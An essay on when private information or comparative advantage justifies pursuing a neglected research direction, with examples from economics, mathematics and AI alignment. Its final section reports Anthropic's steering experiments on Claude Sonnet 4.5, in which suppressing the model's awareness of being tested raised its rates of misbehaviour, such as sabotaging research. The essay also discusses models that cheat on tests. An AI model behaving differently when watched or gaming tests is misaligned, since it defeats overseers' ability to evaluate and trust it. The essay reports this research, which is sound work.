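# When private information or comparative advantage justifies pursuing an unworked research direction

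## Why neglect counts against a direction, and the exception for those with an edge

An unworked direction is a line of research that few or no people are pursuing, though others could have considered it. Whether such neglect is a good or bad sign is an old question in economics, usually raised through a joke. An economist and a friend are walking down the street when the friend points at a $20 bill on the pavement. The economist tells her not to bother, because if it were real, somebody would have picked it up already. Barry Popik's *If it were a real $20 bill, someone would have picked it* collects printed versions in which the bill is worth $10 or $100.

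The joke targets the efficient markets hypothesis, which Olson (1996), in *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk*, describes as the idea that share prices already take account of all pertinent public information. If so, an investor does as well by choosing shares at random as by relying on experts. The economist John Kay thinks the man in the joke is mostly right, because people seldom drop banknotes, others pick them up quickly, and something that looks like one is probably litter. Kay calls the hypothesis "90 per cent true" and leaves the remaining tenth to a few skilled searchers. Slate Star Codex's *Money On The Ground* (2014) argues that an easy, riskless way to make money probably has a catch if it has been available for more than a very short time. A writer at Econlib instead describes a pavement with plenty of bills on it, but leaves and mud cover them and somebody has to find them.

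In an efficient field, where researchers take up good directions soon after they become feasible, the neglect of a feasible direction is evidence against it. The idea may not work, or somebody may have tried it and given up without publishing. This evidence is stronger when more people could have done the work and have had longer to do it, but it remains probabilistic, and its strength in a given case depends on why they passed the direction over.

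### The argument applied to research

In *The Efficient Market Hypothesis in Research* (2021), Bai Li, a computational linguist at the University of Toronto, compares a problem solvable with existing means to a mispriced share. A researcher exploits the opportunity by solving the problem and publishing, after which nobody else can publish the same thing. Li's example is BERT, a language model released in 2018 that beat the best earlier results on standard language-processing tests. Researchers raced to apply it to every important problem in the field, and by the middle of 2019 they had used up the straightforward applications.

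Li treats the hypothesis as an approximation whose accuracy depends on who is applying it. It is very nearly always true for outsiders, so an outsider who thinks a whole field has missed something is probably mistaken. It is true less often for experts in areas that only a handful of people understand, because they can see opportunities before others take them. Li's rule of thumb is that a relatively obvious idea is probably not a real opportunity if the tools for it have existed for about three years or more. He is more hopeful when the tools are only a few months old, when the work needs data or resources that nobody else has, or when it takes a rare combination of insights that conceivably nobody has put together. Opportunities created by new tools disappear fast because the tools are available to everyone, within about a year in the case of BERT. Opportunities that depend on exclusive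 data or unusual combinations of knowledge can last longer because only particular people have them.

Three years is one researcher's rough figure from a field with shared benchmarks and quick experiments. In a field where a single experiment takes five years, three years of neglect is much weaker evidence against a direction.

Some cases are also awkward for the rule. Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing random samples from complicated probability distributions, in the early 1950s. Bayesian statisticians had many problems that called for such samples, and one of their leading journals published a general version of the method in 1970, but they adopted it only around 1990. A statistician who had the idea in 1975 and followed the three-year rule would have dropped it. Similarly, Robert Gallager invented a family of error-correcting codes in 1963, but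 nobody showed until 1996 that a slight variation came very close to the theoretical limit on performance.

The statisticians seem to have lacked someone who knew both what the physicists' methods could do and where Bayesian computations got stuck, which fits Li's exception for rare combinations. When a reader put this history to him, Li conceded that the hypothesis holds better for incremental research than for groundbreaking ideas, but he still applied it to ordinary papers. He thinks that if a typical paper at the main language-processing conferences had never appeared, somebody else would almost certainly have published something very similar within a year or two.

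It is less clear how far any of this applies to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. One commenter on *ML is an inefficient market* said that the claim of efficiency holds only for problems that machine-learning researchers find interesting and somewhat tractable, and not for safety research. This is one person's impression, but it points to a gap in the joke, because fewer people want the answer to a given research question than want a $20 bill.

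### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Researchers compete mostly for publications, citations, grants and jobs, and a direction can be valuable while offering little of any of them. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated three ideas in *An Equilibrium of No Free Energy* (2017).

A price is *efficient* relative to a given person if that person cannot predict which way it will move on average. The price may still turn out to be badly wrong, but nobody with the same knowledge could have predicted in which direction. Research has no prices, so the parallel is loose, but natural language processing was close to efficient relative to outsiders after researchers rushed to work on BERT. In mid-2019, an outsider had little hope of naming a straightforward application that the specialists were undervaluing.

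A system is *inexploitable* if the people who notice its mistakes cannot gain from them. Yudkowsky's example is housing. Investors who think the houses in a town cost too much can decline to buy, but they cannot bet on a fall, so prices stay too high. An underpriced house does not stay underpriced, because any of thousands of buyers can buy it. Fashionable research methods resemble the overpriced houses. A researcher who is sure that a popular line of work will fail can stay out of it, but she gains nothing by being right, and the work goes on attracting students and grants. She can therefore be right that a field is wasting its effort and still have no good direction to pursue.

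A system is *adequate* for some purpose if the people in it have already taken the easy opportunities to serve that purpose. Yudkowsky's example of research failing this test concerns seasonal affective disorder, a winter depression. The standard treatment is half an hour in front of a 10,000-lux lamp. He wondered whether patients who did not respond would do better with far more light, searched for a trial and found none. He then strung up well over a hundred bulbs in the flat for his wife, whose symptoms mostly went away. One patient without a control is weak evidence about the treatment, but the argument depends on the missing trial, and Yudkowsky finds it quite believable that nobody had run one.

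He explains such gaps with a toy model of academia. Suppose some researcher will take up any visible project that brings two citations per day of work, and some funder will back any project that brings enough prestige per dollar. A project needs both a researcher and a funder, so one that would do an enormous amount of good but brings neither citations nor prestige stays undone. If funders cared only about the good done, a single researcher willing to forgo citations could close the gap. But because both groups have other goals, an altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.

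When researchers in a field are not competing for what a direction would produce, their neglect of it is weak evidence about its merit and much better evidence of how hard it will be to get paid, published or hired for pursuing it. Li makes a similar point about pandemic research, which brought little recognition before 2020 and attracted many newcomers, including Li, as soon as Covid-19 raised the rewards.

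Different aims can therefore explain why a direction is open, but they do not make anybody better at working on it. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-scepticism even slightly can produce an argument from inadequacy for almost any field. The dispute over modesty, or how far to defer to the apparent judgement of others, starts from this problem.

### Why some return to private information has to remain

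Even if everybody in a system wants the same thing, the system cannot be perfectly efficient if finding things out is costly. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed this with a simple model of a financial market.

Traders in the model choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset is u = θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which pushes the price up. The others see only the price and can infer θ only partly from it, because the supply of the asset also varies at random. A high price could reflect either a high θ or a short supply.

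As more traders pay, the price gives away more of θ and the advantage of having paid shrinks. Traders stop switching sides once the informed and the uninformed do equally well, counting the cost. As long as there are some of each, this happens when

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac),

where a is the traders' aversion to risk. The left side compares the uncertainty left to somebody who sees only the price with the uncertainty left to somebody who has paid. Whenever information costs something the ratio is above 1, so the price never catches up with what the informed traders know. If ac is 0.1, for instance, the uninformed face about 22 per cent more variance. Dearer information means a wider gap. The amount of noise in the supply, oddly enough, makes no difference to the gap: more noise hides more of θ, but it also induces more traders to pay, and in this model the effects cancel exactly.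 Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

If there is no noise and information is cheap enough to be worth buying, the market has no equilibrium. The price would reveal θ to everyone, so each trader who had paid for information could do just as well without paying. But once nobody pays, the price contains no information, and paying becomes worthwhile again. A finance professor sums this up in Kellogg Insight's *The Groucho Marx Theory of Efficient Markets* (2019) by saying that markets remain efficient only if enough people believe they are not.

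The impossibility result depends on assumptions. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) describes an efficient market that still gives traders a reason to acquire information, provided that the asset's value differs enough from trader to trader. The choice between the models matters little for research, because people who acquire information benefit from it in both.

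Learning whether a direction will succeed takes months of reading and experiment. If the published state of a field already revealed the answer, nobody would spend those months, and the answer would not be there to read. We should therefore expect some directions to be better than they look, and expect researchers who look closely to benefit. But that benefit is easy to overestimate. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, all traders pay the same cost for information, and their gain from it only covers that cost. Similarly, a researcher who needs as much time and effort as anyone else to get the information should expect to do no better than they do. To do better, she needs to have got it with less effort, for example because she ran the crucial experiment for another purpose or learned the method in an earlier career.

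### Ability edge and information edge

Investors call such an advantage an edge. In The Deep Dish's *Efficient Market Hypothesis Is Not Dead*, Richard Meadows uses the word for an information asymmetry that the market has not yet priced in. He argues that nobody should expect to beat the market without one, except by chance. Research needs a wider definition because researchers have to do the work as well as bet on it. A research edge is a skill, dataset, form of access or background that lets someone do or judge a piece of research better than those who passed it over.

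Someone has an *ability edge* if they can do the work better or with fewer resources than others. In *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World*, John Wentworth (2019) gives the example of somebody who knows both macroeconomic modelling and proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Becoming a world expert in either is hard, but so few people are good at both that such a person may be the best qualified in the world for problems that need the combination. This only helps if there are useful problems of that kind, and Wentworth notes that there are few for a combination like table tennis and sprinting.

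Someone has an *information edge* when they can better judge whether the work will succeed because they have evidence that others lack. Suppose an engineer at an AI company, while fixing an unrelated fault, notices that a simple measure of a model's internal activity shifts just before the model starts to cheat on a test. Outsiders who considered detecting cheating this way, and dropped the idea, never saw the shift. She may be no better than they are at building a detector, but she has a reason to think one would work.

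An ability edge explains the neglect. Others left the direction alone because it was too hard or too expensive for them, so their absence is weak evidence of how it would go for someone who finds it neither. This doesn't settle whether the result would be worth having. An information edge is evidence to weigh against whatever reasons others had for staying away, but it doesn't explain their absence. The case for going ahead therefore depends heavily on how strong that evidence is and whether others really lack it. An information edge is also harder for an outsider to check, since people who claim unusual skill can usually point to earlier work, while someone with private evidence may have nothing they can show.

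Being better than others at a task is still not enough reason to take it on. A researcher has an *absolute advantage* at a task if she is more productive at it than others. She has a *comparative advantage* if she would give up less other work to do it than others would. Even the most productive person available may not have a comparative advantage.

A researcher with an edge that others lack must decide whether to put her next months, and somebody's money, into a direction they have left alone. She does best to start by asking why they neglected it, because her edge helps only if it addresses the actual reason. A rare dataset, for example, doesn't help if people avoid the direction because no journal will print the results. Then she can ask what her edge consists of, whether data, access to models, skills or disciplinary background, and whether the direction beats the best other use of her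 time. By this point she will probably have convinced herself, so she should next consider how far people in her position overrate what they can see, and which tests would tell a real edge from an imagined one. If the case holds up, she can start with a short, cheap pilot, decide in advance what result would end it, and commit more as the results come in.

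## Finding out why a direction has been left alone

Bayes' rule shows how much neglect should count against a direction. It starts with the odds that the direction is good, meaning that a competent person who pursued it would get a result worth having. It then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a good direction would still be unworked divided by the chance that a bad one would.

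In a made-up example, 1,000 directions look equally plausible on paper, but 200 are good and 800 are bad. The field is fairly efficient, so researchers have taken up 90 per cent of the good ones and only 20 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 20 good unworked directions and 640 bad ones. Somebody who picks one of these 660 at random has about a 3 per cent chance of getting a good one, down from 20 per cent before she knew that nobody was working on it.

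Now suppose the work needs something essential that almost nobody has, such as a particular dataset. Nearly all such directions stay unworked whatever their merits, say 95 per cent of the good ones and 99 per cent of the bad ones. This time 190 good ones and 792 bad ones remain, so the chance that an unworked direction is good is 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent it started at. For someone who has the dataset, and so has an ability edge, the neglect is very little evidence against the direction. But the fact that others lacked the dataset is no reason to raise the estimate above where it started.

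Only evidence about the direction itself can do that, and private information can supply it. Suppose the engineer who noticed that a model's internal activity shifts just before it cheats would be four times as likely to see such a shift if a detector based on it would work as if it would not. Her observation then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If others lacked something essential, it raises the odds that the detector would work from 190:792 to 760:792. If she can't explain the neglect, the odds rise only from 20:640 to 80:640.

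| Chance that the direction is good | Without a private signal | With a signal of ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect unexplained | 3% | 11% |
| Others lacked something essential | 19% | 49% |

In this example the explanation improves the odds almost eightfold and the signal only fourfold. An afternoon spent finding out why nobody else has pursued the direction can therefore help more than another week spent strengthening the signal. Even an uncertain explanation helps. If she had judged from what others own and know that there were even odds of their lacking the essential thing, the chance would be about 13 per cent without the signal and 37 per cent with it.

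These results depend heavily on the 10 per cent. If a small or slow field leaves half of its good directions unworked, unexplained neglect lowers the chance only from 20 per cent to about 14. Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* gives an everyday example of the same inference. A friend of his denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply, reasoning that he would have heard about it by now. That reasoning works for the sale of a team's star player, which the press would report at once, but the fall in poverty got little coverage. Similarly, the strength of the argument that "somebody would have done it by now" depends on how reliably the field has done such things in the past.

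The engineer should also make sure that her signal is private. If others saw the same shift and still passed over the direction, she can't multiply by 4 as if the shift were new information.

### Checking that nobody has done it

Sometimes a direction looks neglected, but somebody has already done the work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős and labels each one, roughly, as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. But Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. They used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

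*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a larger search in which an AI system screened 700 of the open problems and human experts assessed the results. The search settled 13 problems, 8 of them by finding an earlier solution. Another supposedly open problem, for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026, had been an exercise in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Even *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems whose compilers audit each entry, dropped one on a second review because the answer was already in the literature.

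Prior work is harder to find in AI alignment than in mathematics, where researchers state problems precisely. The same alignment idea can go by one name among machine-learning researchers and by others among neuroscientists or economists, so finding nothing under one name is weak evidence that nobody has worked on it. Public directories help because they list who is working on what. For example, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a review of technical AI safety, names the main people on one agenda, lists their papers and estimates that it has about 15 full-time staff. A newcomer who finds such an entry for her own direction can write to the people it names.

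### Dead ends that nobody reported

The most worrying explanation for real neglect is that others tried the direction, failed and told nobody. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, show why competing firms would do this. In their model, two firms start on a risky line of research that leads either to a valuable discovery or to a dead end, and they can switch to a safe line with a smaller prize. A firm that makes the discovery patents it, so its rival finds out. A firm that reaches a dead end moves to the safe line and keeps quiet, because an announcement would bring its rival there too.

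The other firm sees only that its rival has announced nothing. If the risky line is good, the rival must still be looking. If it is a dead end, the rival may still be looking or may have found this out and left. Silence is therefore more likely when the line is bad, and increasingly so as time passes. If the rival gets results at an average rate of λ, then after a time t the odds that the line is good have fallen by a factor of

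1 + λt.

In the working-paper version, Akcigit and Liu (2013) illustrate this with a simple calibration to drug development. The weaker firm initially puts the chance that the line is good at 17 per cent, and its rival gets a result about every 15 months. After three years of silence from the rival, the odds have fallen by a factor of 3.3, which brings the chance down to about 6 per cent. The weaker firm then gives up, although its rival may just have been unlucky.

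The two firms together spend an average of 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug. They would need only 11 years if they told each other about their dead ends. Even slight rivalry stops them from sharing this information. When the net return on the safe line is only one dollar, the loss is still 12 per cent of what the firms could achieve by sharing everything.

University researchers seldom have a patent to protect, but many still have reason to stay silent about a failure, because writing it up takes weeks and earns them little. The inference from silence is the same whatever the motive, but it holds only if somebody was working on the problem. In the model, each firm knows that its rival started on the risky line. A researcher looking at an empty direction usually doesn't know whether anybody ever started, and if nobody did, the silence isn't evidence of failure.

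Secrecy can also hide work in progress. Akcigit and Liu recall that Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not notice. They contrast this with the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians solved a problem in 37 days in the comments of a blog, where everyone could see which ideas had failed. When people work that openly, the absence of reported failures is decent evidence that nobody has tried.

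Elsewhere, a newcomer has to ask. The researchers who wrote the closest papers are the obvious people to start with, especially if they promised a follow-up that never appeared. Their former students may know more, since they often did the work, and may have less reason to protect it. Reviewers and grant officers have seen proposals that never became papers, though confidentiality may limit them to a general warning. Useful questions are whether they or anyone they know tried this, how far they got and what made them stop. Asking whether it is a good idea invites opinions from people who have never thought about it. Failures also turn up in theses, workshop papers, appendices, old forum threads, abandoned code and lists of grants that led to no publication.

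If an earlier team did fail, it may hardly have tested the idea. It may have looked for the engineer's shift in a model too small to cheat, or run out of money before it had enough examples. But if it had a suitable model and plenty of examples and the shift didn't appear, the engineer has probably misread her own observation.

### Poor rewards, missing tools and missed ideas

One way to check whether a direction has been neglected because the rewards are poor is to compare it with similar directions. If researchers who depend on the same journals and funders have taken up several that were no easier to publish, poor rewards don't explain why they skipped this one. Another way is to look for people outside the competition for publications and grants, such as professors near retirement, hobbyists or company staff. If some of them had the means to do the work and wanted the answer, poor rewards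 don't explain why they didn't do it either.

A missing tool is easier to check because tools have release dates, and Li's three-year rule also counts from those dates. Listing everyone else who has the tool is harder. Suppose a company lets an academic study the inner workings of its models. Lack of access explains why other academics have left her direction alone, but not why the company's own staff have. If two hundred of them could have done the work and had reason to want the result, she has to explain why they didn't do it. She should also ask whether the tool is essential. If people could have done a crude version of the work without the tool and learned something from it, the tool's absence wasn't what stopped them.

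The most flattering explanation is that nobody has thought of the idea, and this does happen. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until a website drew attention to them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. As *From Solvers to Research* puts it, "Problem obscurity is not difficulty". Other problems that AI solved, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous and the subject of numerous papers, and they had gone unsolved because they were difficult.

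We should not conclude that forgotten problems are usually easy. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The search through 700 open problems is useful because we know how many were screened, and it produced only five solutions that seemed new. The denominator is rough because some of the 700 were not really open, but the result gives little reason to think that a problem picked at random from the list would have been a good bet.

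It is hard to confirm that nobody has had an idea, because people who have one and drop it seldom leave a record. A rough test is to describe the idea briefly to several specialists who haven't discussed it with each other. If they can anticipate the rest of the description, the idea has occurred to people and something else kept them from pursuing it. If they need fifteen minutes and a diagram to understand it, the researcher may be among the first to think of it. That is more plausible when the idea joins two fields whose researchers seldom talk to each other. Statisticians, for example, overlooked physicists' sampling methods for decades.

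### Good reasons

The specialists may also have considered the direction and correctly rejected it. An outsider can easily miss this if she measures success differently from them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, retell the story of a New Mexico village where, in the 1940s, a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1947, 60 per cent of the 84 growers had adopted it. Two years later only 3 per cent were still using it, because the growers had decided that it tasted worse. A visitor in 1949 who knew only about the yields would have thought that almost everyone was ignoring a large opportunity.

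A good reason for leaving a direction alone is usually specific, and people who have never discussed it with each other will often give the same one. Three specialists might tell the engineer that internal activity also shifts whenever a model is unsure of an answer, so a detector would constantly raise false alarms. She has seen the shift before a few episodes of cheating, but to answer this objection she would have to look at cases where the model was unsure and honest. If she has no reply and no data that would supply one, the fact that others have left the direction alone counts fully against pursuing it.

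Some reasons for leaving a direction alone no longer hold. A specialist may have decided years ago that the work would need ten thousand hand-labelled examples, which nobody could afford, and never reconsidered. If a newcomer learns that this was the reason and already has the labels, the neglect shouldn't worry her.

### When people follow each other

A verdict can also be widespread even though few people have examined the evidence. In an *information cascade*, people find it sensible to copy those who chose before them, whatever their own information suggests. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that cascades can happen even if everybody reasons correctly.

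Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to take up a direction that is as likely to be good as bad. Each has a private signal, perhaps an impression from a quick trial, that is right two times in three. Each can see what earlier researchers chose but not what signals they had.

The first researcher follows her signal. The second can infer her signal from her choice. If his own agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and we can suppose that he follows his own. Suppose both stay away. The third researcher then knows that both had unfavourable signals. A favourable signal of her own would cancel only one of them, so she stays away whatever her signal is. The fourth learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position, as is everyone after him. If the first two had made different choices, the third would have been in the same position as the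 first. In general, a cascade begins once the signals inferred for one side outnumber those for the other by two.

Two signals in a row are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree and the process begins again. One cascade in five is therefore wrong. After ten people have chosen, the chance that a cascade has begun is over 98 per cent.

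If fifty researchers have avoided a direction in a cascade, their combined judgment gives odds of only 4 to 1 against it. The last forty or so probably added no evidence, and another person who joins them adds none either. If just ten people had each judged the direction independently and all rejected it, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1.

A newcomer with an ordinary signal should follow the crowd, because a ratio of 2 doesn't outweigh a ratio of 4. But if her signal is right more than four times in five, she should follow it. A signal that is right nine times in ten has a likelihood ratio of 9 and gives odds of 9 to 4 in favour of the direction, or a probability of 69 per cent. Her signal only has to outweigh the two that settled the matter, not the combined knowledge of fifty people.

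The exact figure depends on what undecided people do. In the simplest version of the model they toss a coin, which makes their choices less informative. Two cascades in seven are then wrong, so the odds that the crowd's verdict is right are only 5 to 2. The verdict can be even weaker evidence if one person carries special authority. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that if everyone knows the first person is slightly better informed than the rest, all the others will copy her at once, and the whole crowd's opinion will rest on a single signal. They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from copying the senior ones.

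Cascades rest on little information, so a small amount of new information can end them. Iowa farmers interviewed about hybrid corn had waited an average of nine years between hearing of it and planting it. Bikhchandani and colleagues think the farmers were probably in a cascade of rejection until they got more evidence that the corn worked, though the farmers may have had other reasons to wait.

Unlike people in the model, researchers can see who publishes on a direction but usually can't see who considered it and moved on. Somebody who finds an empty direction therefore doesn't know how many people rejected it, or whether anyone did. A cascade of rejection can form only if people learn about earlier rejections. The 1992 paper gives the example of a manuscript that goes from journal to journal, with each referee aware of the earlier rejections. The same could happen to a grant proposal with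 a known history, or to an idea if everybody has heard that "people looked at that and it doesn't work". The model also assumes that people weigh their own signals correctly, but in laboratory experiments they often don't.

To find out whether a verdict came from a cascade, the newcomer can ask each sceptic what their opinion is based on. If five of them tried the direction separately, or can describe different experiments that went badly, she has five independent signals. If four of them heard it from the fifth, she should talk to the fifth, because there is only one signal.

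### Why neglect alone never recommends a direction

None of the explanations so far raises the probability that a direction is good above the initial 20 per cent. Neglect would raise it only if researchers avoided good directions more than bad ones. It would be strange for researchers to recognise good ideas and all avoid them, since an ambitious one could make a career out of an idea the others were hiding. A few people do believe this happens, usually to their own ideas, which they think experts know to be true and are suppressing.

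AE Studio, a software and data-science consultancy with experience in brain-computer interfaces, has made a more serious case for neglected work. In December 2023 it set out a plan to pursue neglected approaches to AI alignment, with ten examples. It argued that researchers have explored only a small part of the plausible approaches, so somebody should try many of the rest. In a footnote, it calculated that if each of 100 neglected approaches independently has a 1 per cent chance of being crucial, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99 per cent.

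The sum is correct, but a hundred popular approaches with a 1 per cent chance each would also give 63 per cent. The result depends on the 1 per cent estimate, which neglect should make us doubt. At 0.01 per cent each, the chance that any of the hundred is crucial falls to about 1 per cent. A team that can try only ten of them has a chance of under 10 per cent, even at 1 per cent each. One commenter on the plan replied that people neglect some approaches for a good reason.

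The first person to work on a good direction can do the easiest and most valuable part, which is a real argument for going where nobody else is. Being first increases the reward if the direction is good, but doesn't make the direction any more likely to be good.

Besides neglect, AE Studio required that an idea have a reasonable chance of success and that its own staff could contribute, though it said that it probably didn't have a comparative advantage in all ten. Its first idea is to study how the brain produces empathy and similar traits and build something like them into AI, and it offered guesses about why others had neglected this. One is that alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science and may know little about recent cognitive science. If so, the company's neuroscientists have knowledge that others lack, and an outsider could check this by looking at who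 works in the field. Another guess is that people confuse learning from the brain with assuming that advanced AI will work like one. That may well be true, but it is harder to check, and almost anybody whose idea has been ignored could say that others have misunderstood it.

A crank can give many of the explanations in this section. He can say that journals only reward fashionable work, that specialists are too narrow to have thought of his idea, or that they all copy each other. Each of these is true of some fields some of the time, but he would say them whether or not his idea was good, so they are little evidence that it is. A serious researcher who can say nothing more specific has not yet explained why the direction was neglected either.

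A researcher can better explain why a direction has been left alone by giving details that could turn out to be wrong. For example, "This needs transcripts that only two companies keep, and neither has anyone working on it" makes two claims that a sceptical colleague could check with a few emails, whereas "The field is closed-minded" is too vague to check. She could also name someone who tried the work and can say why they stopped, or give the date when a missing tool became available. A crank can invent such details too, but checking them is likely to expose him.

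## Data and model access as an edge

Access is the easiest edge to check. A researcher who has a rare dataset, or who can study the internals of a model that others can only query, can name a step in the work that others could not carry out. A sceptic can then ask whether the work depends on that step. Someone who claims unusual insight can seldom name such a specific step.

Before relying on access to data or a model, a researcher should ask whether the direction needs it, who else has it, how long it will stay scarce, and whether she may publish the results in a form others can check. Asking in that order saves time, because the other answers hardly matter if people could do the work nearly as well without the access.

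Private data that show whether a direction will succeed give an information edge, and access to a stronger model or to a dataset needed for the work gives an ability edge.

### What private drilling data was worth

The oil industry provides the cleanest measurement of such an edge. The US government auctions the right to drill on tracts of seabed, some of which lie next to a tract where a firm has already found oil or gas. That firm knows a good deal about the rock from its own drilling, while its rivals have only seismic surveys and whatever they can see of its production. Each firm submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder pays what it bid.

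Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, examined eight sales of drilling tracts off Louisiana and Texas between 1959 and 1969. Of the 144 tracts in those sales, they used the 114 that bordered earlier federal leases. They worked out what each tract had been worth from later production and drilling costs, and compared that with what the winner paid.

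Oil firms with a neighbouring tract won 62 per cent of the tracts they bid on and made profits of about 44 per cent of the tracts' value. *Optimal Selling Strategies for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Buyer* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 1993) puts those profits at about $5 million a tract over a slightly longer period. Firms without a neighbouring tract made roughly nothing on average.

The outsiders' average combines gains on tracts where they outbid a neighbour with losses on the 19 tracts where no neighbour had bid. Those 19 were worth about as much as they cost to drill, so the winners lost roughly what they had paid for them. A researcher should be similarly wary of a direction that people with better access could easily have taken up but didn't.

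Outsiders have a reason to bid because, if they all stayed away, the neighbour could offer the minimum price, and any outsider could then win a good tract by offering slightly more. In Hendricks and Porter's model, the neighbour prevents this by bidding the average value of the tract over all the cases in which its own estimate would have been lower. For example, if its estimates range evenly from zero to $20 million and there is no minimum price, it bids $8 million for a tract it thinks is worth $16 million. The outsiders vary their bids unpredictably and break even on average, while the neighbour keeps the difference between what it thinks a tract is worth and what it pays.

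The bids confirm that the neighbours knew more. The neighbours' bidding, together with public facts such as the size of a tract, accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in how profitable the tracts turned out to be, while the outsiders' bidding accounted for only 15 per cent.

These tracts were also somewhat neglected. They attracted an average of 2.7 bidders, compared with 3.5 for tracts in unexplored areas, even though they were worth more than twice as much on average. Outsiders had good reason not to bid against a better-informed neighbour, so the neighbour could not take their absence as evidence that a tract was bad.

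The neighbours' profits depended on their not competing with each other. On 74 of the tracts, more than one firm owned a neighbouring lease, and competition between them should have removed most of the profit. But fewer than a quarter of those tracts drew bids from more than one neighbour, and Hendricks and Porter conclude that the firms probably coordinated, which the rules allowed. Five university groups with the same dataset seldom coordinate, so each should expect a much smaller advantage.

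The neighbours also had to pay for their drilling data, by buying and drilling the first tract. Hendricks and colleagues point out that the prospect of a profitable second auction probably raised the bids in the first. Somebody who takes a job at an AI company only for access to its models should likewise count what she gives up to be there. But the engineer who noticed a shift in a model's activity while fixing something else got her evidence with little extra effort.

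### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release on 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 per cent of cases its reply mentioned that the scenario looked like a test. The perfect score could mean that the model was well behaved, or only that it behaved well when it recognised a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that the low rates of deception in its own tests were partly due to this awareness (Fortune, 2025).

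Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, could also alter the model's internal activity while it worked through the scenarios, as the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes. They recorded the model's activity at the end of two short sentences, one announcing a fictional scenario and the other a real one, and subtracted one recording from the other. The difference is a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that roughly represents "fictional rather than real". The researchers then pushed the model's activity in the opposite direction at every word or part of a word. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts like this and took ten more from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity down into features people can label.

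All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave more, in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios, though most vectors produced rates between 0 and 5 per cent. When the researchers pushed equally hard along ten randomly chosen features, the model never misbehaved, so the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The effect varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to a few per cent, while on scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. On the original scenarios, even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's roughly 11 per cent. Awareness of being tested therefore explains some of the model's good behaviour on some tests. Anthropic says it adjusted the steering strength by trial and error and couldn't entirely rule out that the vectors also carried something about ethics.

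Anyone with an account could have seen the model's remarks about being tested. But an outsider could not have changed its internal activity, because that requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which Anthropic keeps private. Anthropic's researchers also compared versions of the model saved during training, which outsiders did not have, and found that several features related to testing became more active as training went on.

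Making the vectors took less skill than one might expect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes that the best one came from a single pair of prompts, though researchers have put enormous effort into sparse autoencoders. The skill lay in distrusting a perfect score, seeing that steering would be easier than writing scenarios realistic enough to fool the model, and adding the random features as a control. The DeepMind team counts work with model internals among its strengths, but many university researchers have also practised it on models with public weights, so access limited who could run this experiment more than skill did.

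Outsiders can still study the general problem. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project at MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to alignment research, in which Hua and his colleagues trained models to act differently when tested. These models have an advantage over Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers put the behaviour in and know what a successful method should find. But researchers can't use them to learn how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the tests.

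The access a question needs depends mostly on whether it is about one particular model or about models in general.

| Question about awareness of being tested | What it takes | Who can work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a released model mention that it is being tested? | Prompts and replies | Any user |
| Can steering remove an awareness that researchers trained into a model? | A model with public weights | Most groups with some computing power |
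| How would a closed model behave if it didn't notice the test? | That model's weights | The company and anyone it lets in |
| When during training did the awareness grow? | Versions saved during training | The company and anyone it lets in |
| Which training data caused it? | The data, and enough computing power to retrain | The company and anyone it lets in |

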